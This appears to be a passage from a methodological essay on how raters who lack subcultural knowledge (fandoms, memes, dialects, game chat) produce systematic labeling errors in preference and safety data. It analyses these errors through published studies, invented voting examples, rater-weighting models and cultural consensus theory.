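More recent studies gave the same fiction to trained writers and general readers. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages per author. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o by training it further on that author's books.

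The judges compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to the author's style. The 28 writers were the expert judges but never rated their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people from Britain and the United States. Three experts and five lay judges rated each pair, and the majority decided. The table shows how often the AI passage won.

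| AI passage and question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only: better writing | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Prompted only: closer to the author's style | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuned: better writing | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Fine-tuned: closer to the author's style | 81.1% | 80.0% |

With prompting alone, the groups were almost 39 percentage points apart on writing quality. After fine-tuning, they were less than seven points apart, and both preferred the AI's writing.

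Lay judges preferred the AI passage in 56% of 150 pairs, which is not clearly different from an even split, and on style the human passages were slightly ahead. Chakrabarty and Dhillon nevertheless write that these judges "consistently preferred AI writing". Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, give a firmer answer from a larger panel of 516 general readers. Their study apparently used the same passages and the same 28 experts, so it isn't an independent replication. The general readers favoured the prompted AI's writing, with an odds ratio of 1.82, but had no preference on style.

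Those odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they are. They divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the odds. The 1.82 means choosing the AI passage about 57% of the time. The trained writers' largest figure, 8.16 for the style of fine-tuned passages, means choosing it 74% of the time, or roughly three to one.

The judges' written reasons give the best clue to why the groups differed. Lay judges often said that a passage flowed well or was "easier to follow". One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. That judge may have understood the passage but not known that the long sentences were part of the assignment.

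Another pair, about a character named Kant, comes closer to subculture illiteracy. One version used a lot of internet slang, which an expert praised for showing that Kant was an "internet-addicted millennial". A lay judge had to reread that version and preferred the other one for its simple language.

The groups differed in more than their knowledge of conventions, though. The experts earned $75 or $100 for every ten comparisons, while the 516 general readers earned about $15 an hour, so the experts may have read more carefully. The experts had also trained in the same kind of programme as the writers they were judging and could have shared their tastes. They also seem to have disliked features typical of AI prose. Passages that scored higher on an automatic AI detector won less often among the experts, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers didn't penalise such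 passages.

Experts can also fall back on fluency. One writer, after learning that they had preferred some AI passages, admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had picked the easier text over the more distinctive one.

The two groups may have agreed more after fine-tuning because the polished passages were now also faithful to the author's style. A prompted model from 2024 wrote smoothly but in its own manner, and a judge had to know what to look for to see the problem. A fine-tuned model wrote smoothly in the author's manner, so both groups could choose it. If so, a developer should worry most about lay raters when one answer is better written and the other is more faithful. The lay judges' results for style also suggest that a reference text is not enough, since they had the original in front of them and still didn't see the differences that the experts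 saw in prompted passages.

Both papers tested models from 2024, so the results don't show whether trained writers would still reject fiction produced by prompting current models. Fan fiction is also harder to judge in one respect, because a rater who compares two Murderbot stories usually gets no sample of the books, whereas in these studies the style to be imitated was on the screen or in the instructions.

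None of the studies reviewed here compares fans with non-fans on the same preference pairs, so the claim that outsiders would choose the embrace is an inference from research on poets, students and literary fiction. A researcher could test it without much difficulty by asking fans of the source, fans of other things and people who read no fan fiction to choose between two answers to real fan-fiction requests. The researcher would then explain the characters to the last two groups and ask them to choose again.

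### Jokes and memes

A joke that depends on a reference is easier to misjudge than a story, because a rater who misses the reference may find nothing else to judge. On the Chinese internet, a "human outline master" is a player in a shooting game whose bullets all miss, as if tracing the target's outline. Suppose a user wants a caption for a video of a friend playing badly. One answer uses the phrase and the other says "Practice makes perfect!" A rater who doesn't know the phrase may think the first answer praises the friend's drawing.

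The phrase comes from a dataset of 1,458 popular Chinese expressions in *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Seven language models explained 240 of them, gave their origins where known, and wrote example sentences. Three people rated each set of answers for accuracy. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), averaged 0.44 but varied a great deal with the type of expression. Each type had two batches of 20 expressions.

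In a separate test, three people chose the meme that best filled a gap in a sentence. The table shows the results of both.

| Type of meme | Kappa, two batches | People's accuracy at filling the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slang | 0.28 and 0.27 | 95.0% |
| Phrases about everyday experiences | 0.36 and 0.39 | 93.3% |
| Irony, metaphor and similar devices | 0.32 and 0.49 | 83.3% |
| Puns on similar sounds | 0.41 and 0.40 | 88.3% |
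| Quotations | 0.42 and 0.52 | 82.5% |
| Abbreviations | 0.74 and 0.71 | 89.2% |

Xie and colleagues conjecture that raters disagreed about slang because some knew the culture behind it better than others, whereas abbreviations are straightforward. This is reasonable, but their data give it little support. Before rating anything, the raters saw every meme's true meaning, its origin if known, and three examples, which should have removed much of the difference in what they knew. Slang was also the type people handled best in the gap-filling test.

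A statistical explanation fits at least as well. Kappa, like alpha, can be low when nearly all the ratings are the same, and most ratings for slang and everyday phrases were probably favourable because the models explained them comparatively well. Abbreviations were among the hardest types for the models, so their ratings were probably a more even mix of good and bad, which makes a high kappa easier to reach.

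The dataset is also a poor guide to truly niche humour, because the researchers removed every meme that none of their five annotators recognised. Ordinary raters would be most likely to misjudge those memes. The dataset does show that explanations help models, though it doesn't show the same for people. GPT-4o's accuracy on the gap-filling test rose from 73% to 90% when the researchers supplied the meaning of each option.

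### Whether lay taste is the right standard

One can argue that lay raters are the right judges and experts' preferences are irrelevant, because most chatbot users are not poets and what matters is whether they enjoy the poems. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024), in a post with the same title as Porter and Machery's paper, argued that the "poor quality of human taste" does little to reduce the importance of their result.

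For some purposes, novice ratings are the right measure. Kaufman, Baer and Cole compare them to the People's Choice Awards, which may be a worse guide to creativity than an award from film directors but a better guide to what will sell. Someone who wants a birthday poem for an aunt needs one that she will like, and other aunts might choose a better one than poets would. The same applies to a publisher who wants to know what the public will buy. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. That result is useful information about the people who take such quizzes, even if novelists disagree with them.

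A rater can be an ordinary reader without being typical of the users who send a particular request. Someone who asks for a Murderbot story has probably read the books, and the rater may not have. Both are lay readers of literature, but the user is the expert on this topic. Respecting the user's taste means finding out what fans like, and non-fans are no better a guide to that than poets are.

The argument also fails when the user specifies the standard. A user who asks for an imitation of David Foster Wallace has asked for long sentences, even if the rater dislikes them. Marking them down without knowing this is an error rather than a difference in taste.

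Even where lay taste is the right standard, a handful of raters may not be enough to reveal it. The lay judges in the two fiction studies barely agreed, with kappas between 0.07 and 0.26, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for the trained writers. The average preference of 516 people is fairly stable, but a group of three or five of them can easily prefer the opposite. The average may also suit few people well, because readers who love difficult prose and readers who hate it would both get something in between.

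Some requests for fan fiction come from casual users. A person who has watched one episode of the *Murderbot* television series and wants a heartwarming story might like the embrace much better than the soap opera, and for that person the outsider's label is right. A rater who sees only the request can't always tell which kind of user wrote it, though a fan term like "hurt/comfort" is a good hint that the user is a fan.

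## Why shared misreadings do not average out

Collecting more labels reduces random error, because mistakes that differ from rater to rater tend to cancel out, but it doesn't reduce systematic error, in which all raters err in the same direction.

Suppose each rater's score for an answer is the correct score, plus an error b that all raters share, plus a personal error with standard deviation σ. If the personal errors are independent and average zero, the mean of n scores has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n. With b = 1 and σ = 2, that is 5 for one rater, 2 for four raters and 1.04 for a hundred. Adding raters reduces only the second term, so the expected squared error never falls below b², which is 1 in this example.

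*Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* (2023) also separates random variation from systematic disagreement, but it's less clear which one results from missing knowledge. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) counts mistakes from a lack of domain knowledge as random and attributes systematic mistakes to ambiguity in the task. That is reasonable when raters guess at what they don't know, or when each rater lacks a different fact. It doesn't fit the *Persona 4* scene, because the food court is likely to look odd to most people who haven't played the game.

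### An invented vote

The following numbers are invented. A large pool of raters compares the two *Persona 4* scenes, and the food court scene better answers the request. Ten percent of the raters know the game and choose that scene 90% of the time. The other 90% don't know the game, think the food court is a mistake, and choose that scene only 20% of the time. A rater picked at random is therefore right 27% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2).

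The majority vote of three raters is right when at least two of them are, which happens 18% of the time (3 × 0.27² × 0.73 + 0.27³). With five raters, the majority is right 13% of the time. The table compares this pool with one in which the outsiders guess and one in which every rater makes scattered errors.

| Raters per item | Outsiders misread the scene (20% right) | Outsiders guess (50% right) | All raters make scattered errors (73% right) |
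|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 54% | 73% |
| 3 | 18% | 56% | 82% |
| 5 | 13% | 57% | 87% |
| 11 | 5% | 61% | 95% |

Majority voting amplifies the raters' existing tendency to be right or wrong. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority is right more often than its individual members if each is right more than half the time, and less often if each is right less than half the time. Outsiders who guess are mostly a waste of money, since the small informed minority still tips the vote the right way, but outsiders who misread the subculture make the majority less accurate than a single rater.

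Extra votes would help in this example only if outsiders were right at least 46% of the time or insiders made up 43% of the pool. Few general-purpose pools will contain that many people who know any one game.

Requiring unanimity is a poor safeguard here. The five raters unanimously choose the castle 21% of the time and the food court about 0.1% of the time. If a developer kept only the unanimous labels for pairs like this one, more than 99% of those labels would be wrong.

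No study has measured how often outsiders choose the better answer to a fan-fiction request, so the 20% may be too low. In the meme study by Zhu and colleagues, outsiders picked the right meaning more often than not. But that average can include memes that nearly everyone understood and others that nearly everyone misread. Real raters can share a blind spot, as Patton and colleagues' two students did for gang hand signs.

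Researchers still commonly use a majority vote as the reference label. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a benchmark of harmful social media posts about US elections, treats the majority label from its human raters as ground truth and scores language models against it. All 34 raters were at least 25 years old, and only two were under 35. If a post used teenage slang that none of them knew, a model that understood the slang would lose points for labeling the post correctly. The benchmark's design gives no way to tell how often that happened.

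Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem, because models can share gaps in knowledge too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that a consensus of models averages out independent noise but gives less protection against shared mistakes. Models from the same family, or with similar training data, are especially likely to make the same errors. *JABER* (2026), a system for checking labels, therefore considers two explanations when raters agree, that the label is correct or that the raters share a bias. It weighs the two to decide whether to pay for more evidence.

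### Weighting raters by reliability

If a few raters are better than the rest, a project can give their votes more weight, but it has to identify them without knowing the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) offered a solution for medical records, and many labelling projects now use it or a method derived from it.

In a simple version, the computer takes the majority label for each item as a provisional answer and measures how often each rater matches it. It then recounts the votes, giving a rater with estimated accuracy p a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right half the time gets 0. The new count produces better provisional answers, which give better estimates of accuracy, and the computer repeats the two steps until the results stop changing.

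Dawid-Skene works well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre raters, none of them worse than chance. With three labels per item, Dawid-Skene scored 0.887 and majority voting 0.854. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyzed a crowd of random guessers that includes a few perfect experts. They proved that if the number of experts grows more slowly than the square root of the size of the crowd, majority voting ends up no better than a coin flip, but Dawid-Skene can still recover the answers. It can pick out the experts because they agree with one another and the guessers don't.

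Outsiders who share a misreading also agree with one another, so the method can mistake them for the experts. The next table adds everyday items to the invented pool. It assumes that every rater labels these correctly 75% of the time, and that each item has enough raters for the consensus to be right about the everyday items and wrong about the niche ones.

| Share of items that are niche | Insider's estimated accuracy | Insider's weight | Outsider's estimated accuracy | Outsider's weight |
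|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74% | 1.03 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 20% | 62% | 0.49 | 76% | 1.15 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 | 80% | 1.39 |

In a dataset made up entirely of such items, the method gives insiders a negative weight. It treats an insider's vote for the food court as evidence for the castle, and as stronger evidence than an outsider's vote for the castle. The developer could not detect this from the votes alone because, as Gao and Zhou's analysis shows, the true labels and their opposites explain the votes equally well. Gao and Zhou choose between the two sets by assuming that the average rater is right more than half the time. Here the average is 27%, so that assumption leads to the wrong set.

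The 2% row is closer to a general preference dataset. Its two weights are nearly equal, so the method works much like an ordinary vote. It hardly penalises insiders, but it also gives them no extra weight on the few items that only they understand, where the ideal weights would be 2.20 for an insider and −1.39 for an outsider.

An insider's weight falls further if they seek out the material they know. Suppose niche items make up half of what one *Persona* fan labels but remain rare in the dataset. The fan's estimated accuracy falls to 42.5% and their weight to −0.30, so the method also discounts their good labels on everyday items.

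Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), working on medical scans in *Learning From Crowds*, warned that a majority vote fails when novices give the same wrong label and outvote the only expert. Their method weights raters by estimated skill, but it too starts from the majority vote. It also assumes that a radiologist is equally good at all kinds of cases and that radiologists err independently. Raykar and colleagues concede in footnotes that neither assumption is quite true. Their example of dependence is a cancer so advanced that almost every radiologist spots it, and agreement of that kind does little damage because the shared label is correct.

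Gao and Zhou also examined the case where skill depends on the type of item, using an example they credit to Nihar Shah. Half the raters are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones, and the other half do the reverse. Dawid-Skene gives most of the weight to the raters who are good at common items. In a large dataset, it has at least a 30% chance of making at least one error for every eight rare items. A majority vote does much better because the guesses cancel out and the specialists decide the result. But if the non-specialists were right only 20% of the time on rare items, as in the invented pool, the average rater would be right only half the time on them, and voting would lose its advantage.

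The natural fix is to estimate which kind of expert each rater is, as methods that infer groups of raters try to do. In 2013, Gao and Zhou considered it an open problem whether such an extension could have any guarantee.

### What a reward model learns from the votes

Reward models don't need a single winner for each pair, so a developer could skip the vote and train on every rater's choice. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

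P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

If 27% of raters choose the food court, the best-fitting gap between the scores (the food court's minus the castle's) is ln(0.27 / 0.73), or about −0.99. For an everyday pair on which 75% of raters are right, the gap between the right and wrong answers is ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about +1.10. The reward model therefore favors the misreading by almost as large a margin as it favors the correct answer in an everyday pair.

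More labels of the same kind only make the estimate of −0.99 more precise. Taking a majority vote first to clean up the data would make the error worse, because the reward model would learn a larger gap in favor of the wrong answer. Over many pairs like this one, majorities of three would choose the better answer 18% of the time, which gives a gap of −1.52. For majorities of five, the gap is −1.94.

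Later steps can remove what is left of the minority's view. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic method called rejection sampling, in which a language model writes 16 replies and a preference model (another name for a reward model) picks the two it scores as least harmful. When a method only ranks replies, the size of the gap between their scores doesn't matter. If the food court and the castle competed for the second of those two places, the castle would win every time, even though 27% of raters preferred the food court.

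The −0.99 applies to a reward model that can fit this kind of pair separately. A real one uses the same network for every request, so what it learns from other data also affects the score. It may have learned from thousands of better-understood requests that users want stories to match their source, and its network may encode enough about *Persona 4* to apply that pattern here. It could also extend the raters' mistake to other games. The calculation gives the direction of the labels' effect, but the size of that effect on a particular reward model depends on the rest of its training.

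### Why the total score hides it

Suppose niche items make up 2% of the data, and labels are right 27% of the time on those items and 75% of the time on the rest. Overall accuracy is then 0.98 × 75% + 0.02 × 27%, or about 74.0%, which is only one percentage point lower than if the niche items were labeled as accurately as the rest. Even a reward model that ranked every niche pair backwards would lose only 1.5 points.

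On a test of 1,000 pairs, chance alone typically moves a score of 75% by about 1.4 points, so a developer would have no reason to notice the damage. Scoring the 20 niche pairs separately makes it easy to see, because 15 should be right at the everyday rate of 75%, but only five or six would be at 27%.

Even that check needs reference labels from people who know the material. Developers often get test labels from the same pool of raters as training labels. If they do that here, a reward model that always scores the castle higher will match about 73% of individual raters' choices on the niche pairs and 82% of three-rater majority votes. Its accuracy on those pairs would look normal or even good, and correcting the misreading would lower it.

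### Agreement on red-team labels

Agreement coefficients seem to provide another warning, at least for safety labels. Raters in red-teaming have often disagreed about whether an attack worked. In an early example, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) had 324 American crowdworkers carry out 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's language models. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, without any definition of "harmful". At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

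Three other people then reviewed a sample of 1,000 conversations. With the original attacker included, agreement on the five-point scale was only 0.32 (Fleiss' kappa). It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scores to success or failure, and to 0.55 for the three reviewers alone. Part of the low agreement therefore came from the scale and part from the attackers, who may have judged their own work differently.

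Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that the workers could judge everything they had asked the model for, such as instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine. Someone who knows no chemistry may well judge the more detailed recipe more harmful, even if it would produce nothing. Workers' choices between replies were used to train the model that scored harmlessness, so mistakes like this could have passed into later training.

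Fewer people were involved than the large number of labels suggests. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so a gap in one busy worker's knowledge could affect hundreds of conversations. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey about themselves, none was aged 18 to 24. Another thousand labels from the same workers wouldn't fill a shared gap like this, though it doesn't prove that they misread young people's slang.

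Newer figures vary even more. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.799 for harm labels overall, but 0.818 for GPT-4o's outputs and 0.534 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Raters may have found Claude's outputs harder to judge, or the alpha may be low only because so few of them were harmful.

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave raters at Cisco very detailed rules, with more than 300 lines on harassment. The raters judged 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The table shows how often three raters did not all agree on whether someone was trying to cause harm.

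| Category | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The figures for hate speech are probably low largely because HarmBench has no such category, which leaves few conversations to disagree on. In 91 cases the majority of people and the majority of models reached different conclusions. Berlin and Swanda examined these cases and found that people often reacted to content that looked harmful on the surface, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the rules. This error is also systematic, but it arose because raters didn't apply a rule they had in front of them, not because they didn't know a subculture.

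Berlin and Swanda use disagreement between models to find gaps in the rules, and they choose models from different companies because related models share biases. This is a sensible way to settle standards, but it can't reveal a reference that every model misses. A rule that exempts fiction with no real target helps only if the rater recognises that the text is fiction.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automatic evaluators on 1,040 replies to harmful requests. All eight agreed on 928 of the replies, labelling 918 harmless and 10 harmful. The evaluators mostly agreed on the easy cases, since the 112 replies that divided them included 39 of the 48 that a human rater had labelled as successful attacks. Their agreement with the human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.81.

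In one of the disputed replies, Llama 3 responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two filters flagged it for violence, while two other evaluators accepted it as parody. The filters may have had no rule about parody, or they may have reacted to the pirates' threats without detecting the joke.

The first author provided all the human labels in this study. Wan and colleagues admit that this rater could judge whether code would work but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. If all eight evaluators had accepted the same claim, the human and machine labels would have agreed, and the results would not have revealed the error. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers report raters' relevant expertise, which would at least let readers guess where such errors might be.

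### Traces in reward models and filters

If raters' misreadings survive training, models should do worse on material that raters tend not to know. The best evidence on reward models comes from *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), a study of African American English, which the paper calls African American Language. The researchers took 1,843 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and used sets of rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in the dialect. They then checked whether 17 reward models still preferred the answer marked as better in the original.

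All 17 reward models did worse on the rewritten pairs. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 in the worst cases, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was in mainstream English, but preferred the answer that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

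A developer who cares about users of the dialect should take this result seriously whatever caused it. But it is weak evidence about raters, because the study didn't vary who labelled the training data. Mire and colleagues suggest another partial explanation, the dialect's rarity in the preference datasets they could examine. A reward model trained on few examples of a dialect may handle it badly even if all its training labels were correct.

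The rewriting may also have contributed. The rules changed grammar and spelling mechanically, and in an earlier test speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of texts rewritten by the spelling rules at only about 3 out of 5. All 17 reward models preferred the mainstream English answers to the rewritten ones. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, nine models significantly preferred the dialect version, six preferred the mainstream one, and two had no clear preference. This result isn't conclusive either, because the texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, which reward models don't usually score. It does suggest that clumsy rewriting accounted for some of the apparent preference against the dialect.

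The nearest evidence on a hobby comes from safety filters at Anthropic. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe a system that groups conversations with Claude by topic so that staff can study usage without reading them all. To check the filters, they had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, and looked for topics where the ratings and the filters disagreed. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 across topics.

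One exception was *Dungeons & Dragons*, a fantasy role-playing game in which players fight monsters by rolling dice. The filters often flagged conversations about creatures' combat statistics. In an invented example, the paper lists statistics for a holy warrior whose flaming sword does extra damage to the undead. Anyone who has played the game would recognise this as a character sheet, but a filter may detect only the weapons and the damage.

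This looks just like amplified harm, and human raters who didn't know the game could have caused it. But the same filters also wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, which raters would recognize. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the filters reacted to the personal details, which also appear in attempts to track people. A filter could wrongly flag combat statistics in the same way, by associating weapons with violence, even if no rater had mislabelled a character sheet. The paper doesn't explain how Anthropic trained the filters.

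The filters also missed some fiction that Claude classified as concerning, flagging only 31% of conversations in a group about role-play with sensitive themes and no limits. In all these comparisons, mistakes were identified using a Claude model's output, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that models can misread slang and sarcasm when they summarise conversations. This reliance on a model matters little for *Dungeons & Dragons*, where the right answer is obvious, but more for the role-play, where Claude might share the filters' gaps or have different ones.

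### What would show that raters were the cause

The easiest test would be for Anthropic to search its filters' training data for *Dungeons & Dragons* statistics and check their labels. If people had marked them as harmful, misreadings would be a likely cause of the filter's error. If people had marked them as harmless, or the data contained none, the filter must have picked up the error some other way. Outsiders can't run this check on a company's private data, but they could run it on public preference datasets.

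Researchers would need an experiment to show that the labels changed a model's behaviour. They would give the same pairs of answers to insiders and outsiders, train two copies of one reward model that differ only in those labels, and test both on new pairs judged by other insiders. Suvarna and colleagues came closest to this with safety labels, but they chose raters by identity and didn't test what the raters knew. A third copy, trained on labels from outsiders after the references had been explained to them, would help separate the effect of knowledge from that of different standards.

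For African American English, the experiment would also have to rule out a shortage of examples. Researchers could train four reward models, one for each combination of few or many pairs in the dialect and labels from speakers or non-speakers. If accuracy rose with the number of pairs regardless of who labelled them, the main problem would be the shortage, but if it rose only with speakers' labels, the main problem would be the raters. Each reward model would need several training runs, because a difference of a point or two can come from chance. The test for a fandom could be small. If outsiders misread fan-fiction requests as often as in the invented example, a hundred well-chosen test pairs would be enough to tell the copies apart.

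## Who counts as a competent rater

An experiment that compares insiders with outsiders needs a rule for telling them apart. Researchers and companies go by demographic identity, membership of a community, experience or tested knowledge, and they often treat these as interchangeable. Each can admit people whom another would turn away. For the chat of an online shooting game, the rules might look like this:

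| What the developer checks | Example | Who gets in without understanding the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic identity | A man aged 18 to 25 | The many young men who have never played |
| Membership | Belongs to the game's online forum | Someone who joined last week |
| Experience | Played 100 hours this year | Someone who plays with the chat turned off |
| Tested knowledge | Can explain ten phrases from the chat | Someone who learned those ten from a web page |

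Only a test directly checks whether a rater will misread an item. Identity is the easiest thing to check, because the companies that supply raters can recruit by it. It can also matter apart from vocabulary, because the people a slur refers to have a claim to be heard on whether it hurts, which a stranger doesn't gain by passing a quiz on slang.

### Pools formed by identity

The largest test of selecting raters by identity comes from Google and its Jigsaw unit. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues had three pools of American raters label the same 25,500 comments from news sites. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. Five people from each pool rated each comment. All raters had scored at least 75% on a 50-question screening test on toxicity. The test deliberately left out ambiguous cases about the two groups,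 so it checked whether raters could apply the rules without checking what they knew about either community.

The table gives the control pool's odds of applying each label, divided by the other pool's odds. A figure below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label.

| Label | Compared with African American pool | Compared with LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.99 (not significant) | 0.96 |
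| Identity attack | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Insult | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Profanity | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Threat | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 0.96 would put the control pool at a little over 19%. But averages across comments can hide disagreements that cancel out. On about 12% of comments, the control pool's average toxicity score was at least one point higher or lower than another pool's on a four-point scale.

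Of the comments with such a gap, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with 49% of those on which the pools' averages were identical. Goyal and colleagues take this as support for specialised pools. But comments about race and sexuality are contentious for everyone, so two panels drawn from the same pool might disagree about them just as often, and the study does not include that comparison.

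It also provides little evidence about subculture illiteracy, because strangers arguing under a news story seldom use a community's private language. Goyal and colleagues chose identity and lived experience as a "proxy for expertise", partly because activists are hard to recruit in large numbers. Activists who know a great deal about sexism can also misread a dialect. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets in Black-aligned English as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English.

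### Sixteen hours of play

The games company Ubisoft selected raters for their experience with its games. Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023), in *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, needed labels for almost 195,000 lines of chat from two of these games, *Rainbow Six Siege* and *For Honor*. They used social media to recruit adults who had played the relevant game against other people for at least 16 hours in the past year. About half of the raters also identified with a marginalised group. Three raters labelled each line and could see all the earlier chat from the match.

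Sixteen hours a year is under 20 minutes a week, so this requirement is easy to meet. It should still exclude anyone who would take a remark about killing an opponent literally. Yang and colleagues point out that a phrase that is threatening in everyday life may be neutral in a match. Requiring recent play also makes sense because slang changes.

Recruits then had to pass a pilot test showing that they understood the task and accepted a common definition of toxicity. Selecting for a shared standard as well as knowledge should have raised agreement, but it was still only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 for *Rainbow Six Siege* and 0.47 for *For Honor*. The study didn't have non-players label the same lines, so it can't show how much the 16-hour rule improved the labels.

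### Estimating knowledge without an answer key

Testing knowledge requires an answer key, which a developer new to a subculture doesn't have. Anthropologists face the same problem when they interview people about an unfamiliar culture. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) addressed it with cultural consensus theory, which estimates how much people know from how often their answers match one another's. In their example, tennis players mostly give the same answers to questions about the game because they know them, while people who don't play have to guess, so their answers vary.

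In the model, each question has L possible answers. Person i knows the answer to a share D_i of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Two people, i and j, give the same answer if both know it, or if luck brings them together. The probability of a match is

M_ij = D_i × D_j + (1 − D_i × D_j) / L.

Rearranging this gives

D_i × D_j = (L × M_ij − 1) / (L − 1).

The right-hand side is the rate at which two people's answers match, corrected for guessing, which a researcher can calculate from the answers. One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, but three people form three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns. The researcher can then solve for how much each person knows without seeing the right answers.

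Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who had answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. Of three students, here called Ann, Ben and Cal, Ann and Ben gave the same answer to 27 questions, Ann and Cal to 25, and Ben and Cal to 34. With two possible answers, the agreement rates, corrected for guessing, are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70. The square of Ann's competence is the product of her two rates divided by the third, or 0.35 × 0.25 / 0.70 = 0.125, so her competence is about 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.99 for Ben and 0.71 for Cal.

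The real scores, also corrected for guessing, were 0.35, 0.80 and 0.80. The method correctly identified Ann as the weakest but exaggerated the difference between the other two, as one would expect with so few people. Across all 41 students, the estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.93.

The method recovers the answers by giving knowledgeable people more weight, much as Dawid-Skene does. Romney and colleagues added a fourth student, who knew even less than Ann, and the method got 37 of the 40 answers right. The four students had split evenly on ten questions, which a simple majority vote could not have decided, and weighting their answers gave the correct result on seven of them.

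The method made one mistake when it used all 41 students, because most of them wrongly thought that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton (it was Kirk Douglas). Romney and colleagues concede that nobody can fully guard against an error that most people share.

### When two subcultures answer the same questions

The consensus model assumes that each question has one correct answer for everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person's knowledge is the same across questions. A mixture of subcultures breaks the first assumption. Romney and colleagues check for this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain how often each pair of people agrees, after correcting for guessing. If knowledge of one culture explains the agreement, the first factor should be several times as large as the second and have a positive value for every person.

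Romney and colleagues applied the check to interviews in Guatemala about 27 diseases. When people said which diseases were contagious, the main factor explained 69% of the variation and the next only 8%. When they said which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people shared beliefs about contagion but not about remedies.

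The check works when groups differ on most things, but it can fail when they share a language and differ only in slang. In an invented example, ten raters judge whether phrases from a game's chat are hostile. Three play the game and seven don't. Each rater knows their own group's answer 80% of the time and guesses otherwise. The two groups' answers are the same for 80% of the phrases and opposite for the other 20%, where non-players take game slang literally.

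Two raters from the same group then have a corrected match of 0.64, and a player and a non-player have one of 0.38. The data pass the check, because the fitted model gives every rater a positive value and the main factor is more than five times as large as the next, about the same ratio as for the 41 students. The model estimates competence at 0.79 for non-players and 0.57 for players, and it will usually return the non-players' answer on the phrases where the groups differ, which are the ones the developer needed players for.

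Later versions relax the assumption of a single consensus. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a model that allows several "consensus truths", so its method could in principle find one set of answers for players and another for everyone else. A developer would still have to decide which set to use.

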